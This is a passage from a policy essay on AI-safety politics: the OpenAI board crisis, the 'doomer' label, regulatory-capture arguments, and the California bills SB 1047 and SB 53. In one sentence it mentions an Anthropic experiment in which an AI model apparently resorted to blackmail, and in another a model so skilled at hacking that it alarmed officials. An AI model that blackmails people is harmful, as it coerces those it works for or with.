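The directors helped their critics by offering one vague sentence of explanation, then staying mostly silent while employees and investors talked to reporters. On the day of Altman's return, Reuters reported that researchers had warned the board about a discovery called Q*, which could reportedly do grade-school maths. Readers could easily imagine that the directors had panicked over a dangerous machine. Toner didn't give a detailed public account until May 2024, when the coup story was already six months old. That story had appeared only a year after the collapse of FTX had made people distrust effective altruists.

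The story also gave investors a concrete example of safety beliefs costing money. They had treated OpenAI's unusual structure as a formality until its board, whose outside directors held no shares in the company, endangered a share sale worth billions. The sale eventually went ahead, and AP put the company's value in May 2026 at $852 billion, about ten times the 2023 figure. But the crisis did lasting damage to investors' trust in boards that can put a mission ahead of profit.

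People who shared the directors' fears also lost confidence in that kind of board. Jaan Tallinn, the AI safety donor, told Semafor that the crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes". This supports the critics' description of the board, but Tallinn concluded that the world shouldn't rely on such schemes, which is an argument for regulation.

OpenAI changed its governance over the next two years. Microsoft got a non-voting observer's seat on the board and gave it up in July 2024. That October, investors put in $6.6 billion on terms that let them ask for it back if the company didn't restructure. In 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit still appoints the corporation's directors but now owns less than a quarter of it. The company needed enormous sums for computers and would probably have restructured anyway, but after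 November 2023 investors had another reason to insist on it.

Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had together led OpenAI's work on controlling future systems, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded their team.

The effect on Washington is harder to show. Vice President Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, complained that international efforts to govern AI maintained an "atmosphere of fear", according to Platformer. Both remarks resemble what accelerationists said in 2023, but neither mentions OpenAI's board.

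### Dismissing a forecast by describing the forecaster

People who call someone a doomer attribute that person's forecast to temperament. An anxious engineer can still be right that a bridge will fail, so this explanation is useful only if there is some other reason to think the forecast is wrong.

Critics have reasons to doubt warnings of extinction. A forecast of extinction with no date cannot be proved wrong, and nobody would survive to confirm it. Some earlier forecasts failed. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and thought it would probably kill everyone. In 2019 OpenAI held back its full GPT-2 model for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later without the flood of fake news that some had predicted. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the species. It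 also describes a YouTuber whose video about an Anthropic experiment did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", after which it drew 10 million views. People who have seen many failed forecasts and sensational titles may reasonably start to discount such warnings.

But Yudkowsky's failed prediction about nanotechnology is a reason to trust him less, and little reason to doubt Geoffrey Hinton, who didn't make it. The experts' view also concerns imminent danger, so someone can agree with them and still give the survey's median answer of 5 percent over a century. The belief that AI will stay harmless is no easier to test, since only a catastrophe could prove it wrong.

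Many warnings also include claims that people can check much sooner. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, published a month-by-month forecast in 2025 and has since revised its dates. Safety researchers had long predicted that models would become dangerously good at hacking. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model was so good at hacking that Trump's officials began discussing government review of new models before release, and Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access. Platformer remarked that Sacks's "doomer industrial complex" now included a growing number of federal agencies. A model that can break into computers is still a long way from causing human extinction, but the officials who had called these worries exaggerated were wrong about hacking, which could be tested.

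The "doomer" label became harder to use in September 2026. On September 12, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for independent evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination between companies on how fast to go, and international cooperation. Altman and Musk said they agreed. Earlier that year, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers" after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. Now Altman was supporting a slower pace, which accelerationists had always treated as the mark of a "decel."

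Some critics denied the danger, as Trump did when he called it a hoax. Others kept the word "doomer" but changed its meaning. In 2023, accelerationists had mostly described doomers as frightened people who misunderstood the technology. That description did not easily fit the men who ran three of the leading laboratories, so newsletters such as Dossier described doomers as people trying to control AI rather than stop it.

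The lab heads' agreement doesn't prove the forecasts either. They know more about their unreleased models than outsiders do, but a slower race could save them a lot of money, and a company that is already ahead loses less if everyone slows down.

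## The charge of regulatory capture

Companies usually fight regulation, so people get suspicious when the head of an AI company asks for it. Economists already had a theory about such requests. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler of the University of Chicago argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. His idea is now usually called "regulatory capture", though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase in the article.

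### Stigler and the bootleggers

A government can force people to do things that a company can't, so companies have a reason to seek its help. Stigler noticed that an industry with political influence often gains more from a rule that keeps newcomers out than from a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers, who then share it. He cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a single new major airline start since its creation in 1938. He also found that in the early 1930s, states tended to set lower weight limits for trucks where railway journeys were short and trucks competed with trains most directly. Texas and Louisiana halved a truck's permitted load if it served two or more railway stations, because it could then take business from the railway.

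According to an anniversary essay in ProMarket, Stigler "overclaims". Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's milder version of Stigler's theory. A rule can make people safer and still hurt competition. Proving that a medicine works, for instance, is much more affordable for large drug companies than for small ones. So a rule may favour big companies even though none of them asked for it, and it may still be worth having.

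Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) how rules that serve private interests win public support. Baptists want bars closed on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers want the same thing because they sell more illegal liquor when the bars are closed. The two groups don't have to cooperate, and the Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to do what the bootleggers want.

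Yandle's theory doesn't establish whether the Baptists are right about alcohol. It also doesn't imply that bootleggers always win, and he ends his article by observing that saloons have survived and usually open on Sundays. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, he called the theory "perhaps novel but crude".

### Altman's licence and Andreessen's cartel

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government might require licences and tests for AI models above a certain level of capability (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). When Senator John Kennedy asked each witness what rules they would write, Altman proposed an agency that could grant and revoke licences, tests for dangerous abilities such as self-replication, and independent audits. When Lindsey Graham suggested an agency like the one that licenses nuclear plants, Altman said OpenAI would be "enthusiastic". Christina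 Montgomery, the witness from IBM, instead wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI through existing agencies.

Altman also said the law should not hold back start-ups, open-source developers or academic researchers. He suggested requiring licences only for models above some threshold of computing power or, preferably, for those with certain dangerous capabilities. But a start-up that wanted to compete with OpenAI to build the most powerful model would still need a licence from an agency, probably after OpenAI already had one.

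He suggested two capabilities for the list, the power to "persuade, manipulate, influence" what a person does or believes and the ability to help someone create a new biological agent. An agency could test for the second without examining any political content, but to refuse licences to persuasive models it would have to decide how much persuasion is too much. People who fear that AI safety leads to censorship could find better support in his answer than in most of what Jim Jordan's staff later collected.

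Three weeks later, Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's theory to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). His Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" and protected it from start-ups and open-source software. He thinks the bootleggers generally win, because they are cynical operators and the Baptists are naive.

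Andreessen adds that anyone paid to spread alarm about AI is probably a bootlegger as well. This is a poor test because, applied evenly, it would also disqualify Andreessen, a venture capitalist who earns money when AI companies grow. The humanities scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, found that one link Andreessen gave as an example of paid attacks led to Stanford researchers studying AI's benefits as well as its dangers.

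Andreessen cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". He notes that the same banks are now much larger. Peltzman also uses Dodd-Frank as an example, because the cost of complying drove many smaller banks out of business. But the largest banks lobbied hard against much of the law. It may well have helped them anyway, so we can't infer who wanted a rule from the fact that it benefits big companies.

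OpenAI's later behaviour doesn't look much like a plan for a cartel. *TIME* reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied the European Union to loosen its AI Act while Altman praised regulation in public. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". He seems to have preferred regulation when it was vague and distant, which is self-interested but isn't what Andreessen described.

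### Clark's essay and Sacks's accusation

Anthropic became the main target in October 2025. Jack Clark, its co-founder and head of policy, had given a speech at a conference in Berkeley and published it on 13 October in his newsletter, *Import AI*, as "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". He compared himself to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. When the child turns on the light, the shapes are usually clothes on a chair. Clark thought that with AI, people had turned on the light and found real creatures, and that many were trying to convince themselves they saw a chair. He was afraid because he was optimistic about how fast the technology would improve.

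At the end, he told readers to demand information from companies like his, and did not ask for licences. He said people worried about jobs should force the companies to share economic data, and people worried about AI systems with the wrong goals should force them to publish what they know about the problem.

Sacks replied on X the next day: "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He called the company principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who had come from Andreessen's firm, made a different complaint that autumn, one of groupthink rather than insincerity. He thought many AI safety organisations had smart people doing good technical work but hired from too narrow a range of opinion and lacked humility about their biases, which tainted the work.

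Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack perplexing. Dario Amodei answered at greater length on 21 October, writing that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He pointed out that the California law Anthropic had supported exempted smaller firms, and said he would prefer a single national standard.

The point about customers answers only part of the charge. Anthropic could want many start-ups to build products on Claude, such as legal research tools, and still want none to compete with it by training their own large models. The exemption is a better defence. Sacks's claim about the states was also badly exaggerated. State legislators considered more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, many of them about deepfakes, children or hiring software, and they had their own reasons to take up those subjects.

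The quarrel resumed in August 2026 over a "DMV for AI", a federal office that would license models much as a department of motor vehicles licenses drivers. Sacks again accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture. A DMV gives a licence to anyone who passes a published test, whether or not the state needs another driver. The Civil Aeronautics Board, by contrast, judged whether the country needed another airline, and for more than thirty years it decided that it didn't. An AI agency with a clear test might resemble the DMV, but one with broad discretion, advised by experts from companies that already had licences, would be much more prone to the capture Stigler described.

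### What capture would look like

If a company is using safety rules to capture regulation, the rules it supports should burden smaller rivals. Large companies, or at least those that expect to gain, should lobby for these rules and end up making money from them.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is the best test of the charge because it is the law Amodei was defending. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but doesn't require them to get the state's permission before releasing one. The heaviest duties apply only to covered companies that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious safety incidents. Smaller companies above the computing threshold have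 to report incidents and publish some basic information about their models.

New York's RAISE Act ended up with a similar revenue threshold after Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes. Clark had criticised an earlier version in June 2025, partly because he thought its fines could hurt smaller companies. The bill's supporters replied that it didn't cover small companies. Even if they were right, his objection fits poorly with the claim that he wants to crush start-ups.

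Stigler wouldn't have taken the exemptions as a sign of pure motives, because he thought small firms had more influence in politics than in the market and that governments tended to favour them when handing out benefits. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, for example, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 percent of the oil they processed and the largest only 3.8 percent. Legislators may exempt start-ups because start-ups are popular, but the exemption still removes most of the harm Sacks alleged.

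The lobbying also fits the capture theory badly, because most of the industry appeared not to want these laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, but trade associations representing companies such as Google, Amazon and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies satisfy California's requirements by following federal or European rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta had also opposed SB 1047, the stricter bill of the year before. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the final New York law while asking for a federal one.

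Critics can still argue that one company captured the process at the expense of the others. Anthropic published a safety policy in 2023, so a law requiring every company to publish one would require less work from Anthropic than from a rival without one. This is plausible, but the advantage is small, since OpenAI and Google had also published such policies and a well-funded rival could write one in a few months.

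No public accounts show what profit any company has made from these laws. Amodei wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months, but that growth came before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. A reputation for caution may help Anthropic sell Claude to banks and hospitals, but a law that makes every large developer publish its safety plans could weaken that advantage, because customers could then compare the plans.

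### What a transparency law costs

Some invented round figures make the argument about small companies easier to judge. A large developer might need 20 people, at $300,000 each, to comply with a law like SB 53, and spend another $4 million on outside reviewers and lawyers, for a total of $10 million a year. A start-up below both thresholds might pay a lawyer $10,000 to confirm that the law doesn't apply. The comparison doesn't depend much on the exact figures.

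| Company | Yearly revenue | Cost of the law | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up below both thresholds | $20 million | $10,000 | 0.05 percent |
| Company just above both thresholds | $600 million | $10 million | 1.7 percent |
| Frontier company | $10 billion | $10 million | 0.1 percent |

The start-up pays less than the frontier company even as a share of its revenue. The company in the middle row has a real grievance, because the share it pays is about seventeen times the frontier company's. It is also the most likely of the three to become a serious rival, though a cost of 1.7 percent of revenue is unlikely to stop it.

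A start-up also can't cross the computing threshold by accident. The threshold is the same as the one in Biden's order, and ten thousand chips would need about four months, or 2,800 hours, to reach it. At $2 per chip per hour, a single training run of that size would cost roughly $56 million, excluding salaries.

If the legislature removed the exemption and the start-up had to do even half the paperwork, it would pay $5 million, or a quarter of its revenue. A licence could cost more. A young company that spends $10 million a month and has to wait six months for approval would lose $60 million before it could sell anything, while the established company went on selling last year's model. The charge of capture is therefore strong against Altman's 2023 proposal, under which an agency could control who enters the market by refusing or delaying releases. It is very weak against SB 53, which requires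 a published report but gives no agency that power.

A legislature could later shrink the exemptions by lowering the threshold, or turn a reporting duty into an approval process, and companies with large policy teams would be well placed to shape such changes. That is a reason to watch the amendments, but it isn't evidence that the present law already works that way.

### Believing the warning and profiting from it

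Arguments about capture often become arguments about whether Amodei and Clark are sincere. They probably are. Amodei was lead author on a well-known paper about AI accidents in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed, when nobody was getting rich by warning about AI. He now runs a company that could profit from rules its rivals dislike, and the money may well affect which rules seem sensible to him, even if he isn't lying. People find it easy to believe in a policy that suits them, and a company founded by worried people will tend to promote employees who share the worry.

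One person can therefore belong to both of Yandle's groups at once. Trying to judge Amodei's motives won't settle much. Better tests are whether a company keeps supporting a rule after it becomes expensive, and whether it privately asks for exemptions that it doesn't mention in public.

### The same test for the other side

Deregulation has bootleggers and Baptists too. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a George Washington University working paper, applies the theory to the first Trump administration's deregulation and calls the pattern universal, though the moral arguments that win change with the party in power. Many investors and AI companies want Congress to pass one national set of AI rules that overrides state laws. They argue on moral grounds that fifty sets of rules would strangle start-ups and let China win. Some of them surely believe this, and some would also save money under a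 single set of rules.

The start-up argument works well against some laws, such as Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, which the state wrote to cover ordinary employers and fairly small software firms. Those businesses would struggle to follow a different version in every state. The argument works badly against SB 53, because overriding that law would save the start-up in the example above $10,000 and the frontier company $10 million. Companies would be using federal power to avoid a cost, though this isn't capture in Stigler's narrowest sense, since overriding state laws doesn't keep anyone out of the market.

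They have also spent heavily to get it. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the network wants light regulation and a national rulebook. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also large donors. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

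| | Leading the Future | Groups for stronger safeguards, mainly Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Primaries | $27.4 million | $32.1 million |
| General election | about $10 million | $6.9 million (to 20 October) |
| Total | about $37 million | $39 million |

The first column combines a figure from UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* with one from Stan. The second comes from CNBC's analysis of official filings, as summarised in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. Together, the two columns come close to the $79 million that Molly White's tracker gives for AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. A figure of $250 million also circulates, but in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) uses it for the AI and cryptocurrency industries combined.

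So the side Sacks accuses of capture spent at least as much on candidates as the side he agrees with. That slightly supports his charge, since Anthropic is plainly trying to influence who writes the rules. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on condition that the money not go to elections. The condition is weaker than it appears, because a gift for a group's other work can free up its remaining money for campaigns.

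These totals are incomplete on both sides. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Leading the Future has a nonprofit arm that can run issue ads without naming its donors. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing Sledge's investigation, says the network also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group believes broke disclosure rules. Its donors also gave elsewhere. Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million over the election cycle, mostly to Republicans (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, 2026).

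The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Micah Lasher beat Bores by 39 percent to 35. Leading the Future had shown legislators that regulating AI could draw heavy spending against them, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety.

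In the general election the network mostly backed candidates in safe seats. Its most expensive close race was in South Carolina, where it and a linked committee spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Public First's Republican arm also had little success. It spent nearly $857,000 supporting Scott Singer in a Florida primary, but he lost in November to Jared Moskowitz, whom Leading the Future had backed. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

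Stigler might not have been surprised, because he thought industries got the policies they wanted when most voters had no reason to study something like an oil import quota. He believed an informed public vote would have rejected the quota. AI companies could count on that kind of inattention in 2023, but on the night Graham lost, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

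## California's SB 1047 as an "effective altruist bill"

SB 53 was California's second attempt at a law on catastrophic AI risk. The first, SB 1047, reached Governor Newsom in September 2024, after critics had spent months attacking both its requirements and the people who helped write it. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published an outline in September 2023 and introduced the bill the following February. The Senate passed it 32–1 in May. The Assembly passed an amended version 49–15 in late August, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, published by Wiener's office. The Senate passed that version a day later.

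### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered AI models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, if that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered models made by retraining a covered model, if the retraining used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan explaining how it would test for dangerous abilities. Before release, the developer had to test the model, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. An outside auditor would check compliance every year from 2026. Developers had 72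 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model, to the state's attorney general. Cloud companies had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

"Critical harm" included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a lightly supervised model doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity also counted, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not.

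The attorney general would enforce the bill by suing developers. A developer could pay up to 10 percent of the model's computing cost for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model with a computing cost of $100 million, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million. The penalties would apply only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or had created an imminent threat to public safety.

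The bill had no rules on bias, misinformation or political content. The word "equitable" appears only in a section on CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers. Wiener said in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) that separate bills dealt with algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes. Someone worried about censorship might object to the clause on other grave harms, but an attorney general would have had trouble persuading a court that it covered a chatbot's opinions, because those harms had to be comparable to ones such as those caused by a nuclear weapon.

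### The August amendments

Wiener had made large concessions by then. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, lists them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Company officers would no longer have to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Wiener dropped a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and gave its main tasks to an existing state agency, with a nine-member board to approve the agency's rules. He lowered the legal standard from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", the ordinary test in negligence cases. He also limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat.

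The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the changes weakened the bill but made it more likely to pass. Zeff (2024) reported in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* that some of the changes came from Anthropic. Dario Amodei had said in June that this kind of regulation was premature. Anthropic eventually gave the bill cautious support, while Google, Meta and OpenAI stayed opposed, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

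### Who wrote it

In the California legislature, a bill's "sponsor" is usually an outside group that proposes or helps draft it. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund; Encode Justice, a youth movement; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. Critics focused on the Action Fund, whose parent organisation, the Center for AI Safety, had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy.

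Brandon Gorrell made the fullest version of the charge in a July 2024 article for Pirate Wires, a technology publication. He describes how Wiener contacted the Center for AI Safety about regulation, the center set up the Action Fund, and Wiener then asked the fund to co-sponsor his bill. Gorrell claims the fund wrote the bill "in all but name". His evidence is a podcast interview in which Calvin said Wiener had asked the sponsors for help fleshing out his plans. But Calvin also said that the fund gave technical advice, and that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions.

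This shows that an organisation with a lot of effective altruist money helped shape the bill, and that Wiener already wanted to legislate when he approached the organisation. A state senator who asks specialists to draft something technical will depend heavily on them even if he makes the final decisions, so the distinction Calvin drew is real but may not matter much in practice.

Critics also accused the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, of a conflict of interest. He had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety tools and that launched publicly during the campaign. Gorrell argues that Hendrycks stood to profit because developers would need such tools to comply. Hendrycks replied that the bill's audits would check whether a company had done what it promised, not whether its tests were good, and that Gray Swan had no plans to offer audits. The bill's text supports his description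 of the audits, but his reply doesn't address Gorrell's point, because a company preparing for an audit would still need tools to test its model.

So Hendrycks had a conflict of interest, although nobody showed that he had written any clause to benefit Gray Swan. He then gave up his shares. Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the bill, puts their value at about $20 million. Giving them up removed his financial interest in the bill but couldn't satisfy critics whose real objection was to his beliefs.

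### Attacks on the backers

Goldman reported that Garry Tan of Y Combinator responded to a list of the bill's effective altruist supporters with "EA just doing EA things". Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* claims that "doomers" led almost all the groups working on AI policy when Wiener began. The newsletter From the New World attributed the bill to "unscientific Doomer billionaires" who paid the salaries of a co-sponsor.

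Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also opposed the bill. Under its headline, The Stack's *California pushes forward with AI regulations targeting Big Tech* displays a remark, apparently his, that blames AI regulation on "the illusion of 'existential risks' pushed by a handful of delusional think tanks". The remark is partly about the backers, but it also includes the claim that the risk isn't real, which would matter whoever the backers were.

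Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) ran the most visible campaign against the bill, including a website called stopsb1047.com. The firm's fourteen-page letter to Wiener, *Senate Bill 1047* (a16z, 2024), criticizes the bill's text without mentioning effective altruism. *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), an interview with one of the firm's partners, doesn't mention it either. Midha calls the safety concerns "largely science fiction" and the bill "blatant regulatory capture". Most of the attacks on the bill's backers came from social media, newsletters and Pirate Wires.

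Supporters attacked motives too. Hendrycks told Bloomberg that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content".

### Prison, start-ups and open models

The opponents' claims about the bill itself are easier to check, though the answers depend on which version they were reading.

Y Combinator warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener (2024) rightly called this a scare tactic in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. The version of the bill then before the Assembly did require a certificate under penalty of perjury, but perjury means knowingly stating something false, so simply failing to anticipate misuse would not qualify. Andreessen Horowitz argued more convincingly that officers would have to swear to vague judgments about risk, and that nervous lawyers would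 tell them to list every conceivable danger. After 15 August the bill created no new crime, although existing law on filing false documents with the state still applied.

The firm also claimed that the bill would cover start-ups, and Wiener said it wouldn't. Neither was quite right, because the thresholds depended on the cost of a model rather than the size of the company. A start-up that spent more than $100 million on computing for one model would have been covered. The firm pointed out that many AI start-ups had raised more than $100 million, but investors' money also pays for salaries, data and several smaller models. As the firm said, the rule on retrained models had no minimum cost in July, and Wiener fixed this by adding the $10 million threshold. But the firm wrongly claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The duties fell on developers,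 and a person who made small changes didn't count as one.

Midha thought better algorithms would bring many more models under the bill, because future models could match the abilities of a 10²⁶-operation model with much less computing. But a model trained with less computing would fall below the threshold, so if he was right about the trend, the bill would have missed dangerous models rather than burdened small companies. As chips got cheaper, more training runs would also have fallen below the $100 million threshold, which rose only with inflation. The number of covered models would have grown mainly because companies chose to spend more on each one.

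The claim that the bill would ban open models, whose files anyone can download, has more merit. Opponents said no developer could shut down copies on other people's computers. Wiener replied that the shutdown rule applied only to models the developer controlled, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) says the same. But the committee's summary of the June text applies the words "controlled by a developer" only to modified versions and copies, not to the original model. Andreessen Horowitz had spotted a real drafting mistake, which the final text corrected.

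The bill posed a harder problem for companies that wanted to publish their models. Suppose Meta had spent $200 million on computing to train a model and wanted to publish its files. Anyone could then strip out the safeguards with a little further training. The bill would have required Meta to take reasonable care that modified versions would not cause critical harm, but in 2024 no company had a reliable way to make safeguards survive this kind of tampering. Meta might have decided that publishing was too risky. Small developers might then have been unable to build on the model, even though the bill would have imposed no duties on them for doing so. The bill did not ban open models and would have affected only the most expensive ones, but the people who worried about those had a good argument.

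Wiener's letter also contained a mistake. He wrote that the attorney general could sue only if "a catastrophe then occurs", but both the June version of the bill and the final one allowed the state to act on an imminent risk as well.

### Who was on each side

Trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, opposed the bill. NetChoice complained in its *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) that California was copying Europe's failed approach to technology. Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, and the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li also opposed the bill. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told Goldman that he agreed with the aim of making developers accountable, but that the bill ignored large models built by public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers.

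Several prominent Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill, including Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee. In a letter to Wiener, House Science Committee Democrats warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or keep their models out of California, as Meta had recently done with some models in Europe. Lofgren argued that there was little evidence for the bill, that its thresholds had no basis in science, and that defence against nuclear and biological weapons was a federal job. None of her objections depended on the bill's connection to effective altruism.

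Supporters of SB 1047 included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and, with some reluctance, Elon Musk. VentureBeat reported that more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a letter urging Newsom to approve it. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women also asked him to sign the bill. An actors' union has reasons unrelated to effective altruism for wanting AI companies regulated, so the bill had a broader coalition than "EA just doing EA things" implies, though effective altruists provided much of the technical expertise.

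Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 both commissioned polls. In the Center for AI Safety's poll, 77 percent of Californians supported requiring companies to test AI models for safety risks. In the Chamber of Commerce's, only 28 percent supported the bill and 46 percent opposed it. The Center's question included a benefit and no cost. Before asking its question, the Chamber told people that the bill could make small start-ups pay tens of millions of dollars for disobeying "state bureaucrats" and might drive jobs out of California. Most respondents had probably never heard of SB 1047, so the gap between the two results is mainly due to the wording.

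### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he called it "well-intentioned" but objected that it regulated models by size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a company was using a model somewhere risky, and applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions. He disagreed that there was no problem to solve, and agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

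Newsom didn't mention effective altruism, the sponsors or censorship in his veto message. His reasons also didn't match the industry's very well. His concern that small models may be dangerous would normally be a reason to regulate more companies, while the investors wanted none regulated. Earlier that month, according to CBS News, he had told a business audience that the bill could have a "chilling effect on the industry", which may be closer to his main reason for the veto.

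Newsom's veto message also fits poorly with the view that catastrophic-risk bills are the ones that lead to censorship. He contrasted SB 1047 with the more than a dozen AI bills he had just signed, and listed misinformation and deepfakes among the risks the legislature was right to address. One of the new laws restricted deceptive AI-generated content about elections, and a federal judge blocked most of it on First Amendment grounds three days after the veto. The election law had a serious free-speech problem, but Pirate Wires had spent the summer attacking SB 1047.

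### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom asked a group of experts that included Li to recommend a better approach. Li had a conflict of interest because Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up, World Labs. In its report, published in June 2025, the group favoured requiring companies to disclose more. Wiener rewrote SB 53 along those lines.

| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
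| Ability to shut down a model | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Fines | Up to 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Cloud companies | Must identify customers who could train a covered model | No duties |

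Among politicians, Newsom made the most important change of position by signing the new bill, SB 53. Anthropic moved from cautious support to a full endorsement. Meta, which had fought SB 1047, called SB 53 a positive step once it was law. Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted praise from the head of a company that helps businesses build AI agents and from the head of Omidyar Network, a philanthropy set up by eBay's founder.

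The charge of effective altruism seems to have played a much smaller part in the debate over SB 53, though critics had as much material as before. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm was no longer a sponsor, but Nick Beckstead, who used to run Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, was chief executive of a new sponsor, the Secure AI Project. If such ties had mattered most in 2024, SB 53 should have been at least as hard to pass, but it passed more easily because it required much less.

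Opponents still asked who was behind the bill, but they had other suspects. David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. OpenAI, which was then fighting Musk's lawsuit, suspected that he was funding its critics. It subpoenaed Calvin, who by then worked for Encode (formerly Encode Justice), demanding his private messages about SB 53, among other things. Encode denied that Musk was funding it.

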